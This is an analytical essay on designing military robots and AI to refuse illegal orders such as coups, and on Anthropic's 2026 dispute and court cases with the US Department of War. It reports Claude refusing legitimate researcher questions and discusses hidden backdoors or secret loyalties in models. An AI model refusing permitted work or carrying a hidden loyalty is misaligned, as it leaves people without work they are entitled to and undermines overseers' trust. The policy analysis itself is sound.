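American soldiers must obey lawful orders, and a court can punish them for carrying out an order that anyone of ordinary sense would know to be illegal. But military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is obviously criminal, so a soldier who refuses risks being wrong. In 1956, Israeli border police at Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers who were coming home from work, unaware of a new curfew. An Israeli court later ruled that a "black flag" flies over an order like the one the police had followed, marking it as obviously illegal. Officers in neighbouring villages had received similar orders but let people go home.

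Robots that could refuse orders would give a country back some of this protection. A president who wanted to arrest the opposition would again have to worry about whether his army would obey, and he might not try. The benefit would be greatest in a highly automated army, which has few soldiers left to refuse.

The main drawback of training robots to refuse illegal orders is that they would also refuse some legal ones. Suppose an army gives its robots a million orders during a war, ten of them illegal. A model that refuses 95% of illegal orders and 0.1% of legal ones would refuse nine or ten illegal orders and about 1,000 legal ones. About 99% of its refusals would be mistakes, and people would die because of some of them, for instance if a robot mistook soldiers attacking a trench for civilians and didn't fire. The enemy would look for ways to cause such mistakes. If all the robots ran the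 same model, a disguise or false message that stopped one could stop them all.

Commanders could have a way to override a robot that wrongly refuses an order, but someone plotting to seize power would use it too, so it matters who holds the override. A sergeant whose position is under attack needs it within seconds. Clearing a parliament is less urgent, so an override for that could require the agreement of a judge or the legislature.

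A narrower rule would avoid most of the wrong refusals. Coups need particular kinds of orders, such as orders to surround a legislature, detain judges or attack the country's own troops. Robots could follow orders in foreign wars much as they would without the rule, but refuse to use force at home without outside approval. If only 1,000 of the million orders involved force at home, the same error rate would produce about one wrong refusal instead of 1,000.

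Requiring approval to use military robots at home wouldn't work well for a country under invasion. Ukraine does most of its fighting on its own soil, so its robots would need either constant approvals or an exemption for the whole war. A plotter could invent an invasion to get the same exemption, or feed the robots false location data that placed them abroad.

It would be safer for a robot that refuses an order to stop and alert several people outside the chain of command than to fight its commander, since a faulty or hacked robot might also fight its commander. This only helps if the people alerted have some force of their own.

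### When branches of government disagree

South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in an emergency but requires the president to lift it if a majority of the National Assembly's members demand it. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the assembly. Within about two and a half hours, 190 of the 300 members had got into the chamber and voted to end martial law. The head of the army's special forces testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the members out, but the soldiers didn't do it.

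A robot told to decide whether martial law was legal could easily have made a mistake during those two and a half hours. The president had the power to declare it, but his reasons were very weak, and no court had yet ruled. A robot with a simpler rule, never to stop the legislature from meeting, would have acted correctly without having to judge whether the decree was legal.

Russia's crisis of 1993 is a harder case for a rule that robots must never attack a legislature. In September President Yeltsin dissolved parliament, which the constitution didn't allow him to do. The Constitutional Court ruled against him and parliament declared his vice-president acting president, so two men claimed to be commander-in-chief. On 3 October armed supporters of parliament stormed the Moscow mayor's office and attacked the television centre. The next day tanks shelled the parliament building. Robots following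 the rule would not have shelled it, but they would also have been little use against gunmen who retreated inside.

Someone also has to write and update the legal rules that military robots follow. In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, removed the top military lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. A secretary could replace a robot's legal instructions in the same way, and far fewer people would notice a software update. One remedy would be to require a second signature from outside the executive branch for any change to the rules on using force domestically.

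Americans disagree even about reminding soldiers of their duty to refuse illegal orders. In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds published a video telling troops that they can refuse such orders, and President Trump accused the lawmakers of sedition. A government that reacts this way is unlikely to ask its suppliers for robots designed to refuse illegal orders.

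On balance, it seems worth building military robots to firmly refuse a few uses of force at home, because these refusals would barely hinder them in most wars and don't require a machine to settle constitutional disputes. Asking a robot to judge the legality of every shot is much less attractive with current AI, because a human who approves each attack can judge legality better and can also refuse to take part in a coup.

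### Anthropic and the Department of War

The best-documented attempt by a company to limit military uses of AI began with Anthropic's contract with the US defence department, which always barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 the department's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the limits and couldn't see how the department used the model. The department apparently didn't regard the limits as a danger, since it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

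That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth, by then called the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract.

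Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in California, pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

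Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing that they were "very close".

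### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to Michael, the company had suggested in December that the department would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military can't plan properly if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

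The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that was true, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do with Americans' data. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

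There are good reasons not to let a private company set military policy. Voters can't remove Amodei, and a company that could switch off an army's software during a battle would have a dangerous amount of power. But a supplier that turns down a contract doesn't command anyone, and Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors. The concern would be more serious if the military depended on one company. Congress could write limits into law so that neither a chief executive nor a defence secretary could set them alone.

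Michael's case against Anthropic included a fear of secret loyalties, though he didn't use the term. His memorandum of 2 March warned of hidden biases and backdoors, and said the company might change the model's behaviour during a war. The evidence in the California case didn't support this. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government still argued that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivering it. That worry is reasonable for any AI supplier, since tests can miss a hidden loyalty, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

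### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no sign that Anthropic was an adversary.

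The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other case. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, partly because the United States was at war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the court relied partly on the wording of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person". The majority also disagreed with Lin about the motive, concluding that Hegseth acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term and that the company's public statements played no part.

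The D.C. Circuit majority considered it reasonable to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Anthropic had also claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

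On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In a supporting brief, 17 former national security officials from both parties' administrations argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before finding reasons for it. They also warned that AI companies would stop building in safeguards if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could get them excluded, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since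 2018.

The September ruling makes it riskier for a company to build refusals into military AI. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use such designations against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. If a company trained its models never to help detain legislators, a defence secretary could argue that the models might also refuse a legitimate order in a war. This weakens the hope that nobody can unilaterally remove limits enforced by software, because the government can exclude the supplier.

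Removing Anthropic was slow and public. The phase-out was due to last six months, over a hundred business customers contacted the company, and two courts examined the government's reasons. A president who replaced a supplier to get more obedient robots would give the country a similar warning. But Lin's first order came 27 days after Trump's, and a coup could be over in less time than that.

### What other developers accepted

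OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government broke with Anthropic. The parts of the deal that OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful uses" a few days earlier.

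The government would have needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract's ban on autonomous warfare. Under OpenAI's published wording, by contrast, the secretary of war could loosen the limit by rewriting his department's policy, as long as no law or regulation prevented it.

OpenAI relied more on technical control. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with security-cleared employees involved. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater". But if the layer works as OpenAI described, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had with its purely contractual limits. OpenAI would also have some of the control over military AI that the government said it feared Anthropic would have.

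None of these terms mentions a coup. A ban on autonomous weapons would help indirectly, because a plotter would still need human operators, who could refuse. Limits on surveillance would make it harder to find and arrest opponents. But a general could ask any of these models to help plan the seizure of a capital without breaking either restriction, although the plan would be illegal.

### American rules on weapons and troops

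The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, which officials were rewriting in the summer of 2026, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Three senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

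The directive is mostly about accidents and conduct in war. It requires tests in realistic conditions and protection against loss of control, which would make hacking harder. It doesn't limit how many weapons one person can command or address whether those weapons would carry out an order to attack Congress. The department can also rewrite the directive. A 2023 law requires the department to tell Congress about changes within 30 days, but Congress would have to pass another law to block a change.

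The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which bears more directly on the danger of a coup, makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. The largest exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send in troops against a rebellion, or when he decides for himself that enforcing federal law through the courts is impractical.

Courts have enforced these limits slowly and unevenly. In June 2025 Trump sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles against the governor's wishes. In September a federal judge ruled that the deployment had broken the Posse Comitatus Act, but an appeals court put the judge's order on hold. In December the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area while a lawsuit continued.

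Robots would weaken the act even if its wording covered them. Every soldier and officer who takes part in an illegal deployment now has some reason to fear prosecution. In a robot army, only the few people giving orders would have that reason, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. A new law could instead ban autonomous weapons from all domestic operations. Compliance would be easier to check because no one would have to decide whether a particular operation counted as law enforcement.

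### The White House accord

Four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that the president would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

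An external auditor could make it harder for an executive to hide a secret loyalty in a model, provided the auditor looks for one and has full access to the model and its training. The accord protects much less against a president, because he chooses the overseer and the published commitments bind the companies, not the government that buys from them. A company could also leave the accord as soon as an audit became inconvenient, though leaving would attract attention.

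### The weapons talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)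 called it a missed opportunity.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention under which the talks were held has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The talks focus on the laws of war. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), their main concerns are whether a machine can tell civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm, and whether someone remains accountable. The convention covers civil wars for states that accepted a 2001 amendment, but the amendment excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A government that sent robots against protesters, or a general who captured a parliament in one night with little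 fighting, might therefore not break a new protocol.

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. A strong ban could make coups harder, because an army that had never bought such weapons couldn't turn them on its own legislature. The ban would have to cover possession as well as use. It would do the most good in the United States, Russia and China, but the United States and Russia resisted binding rules in Geneva.
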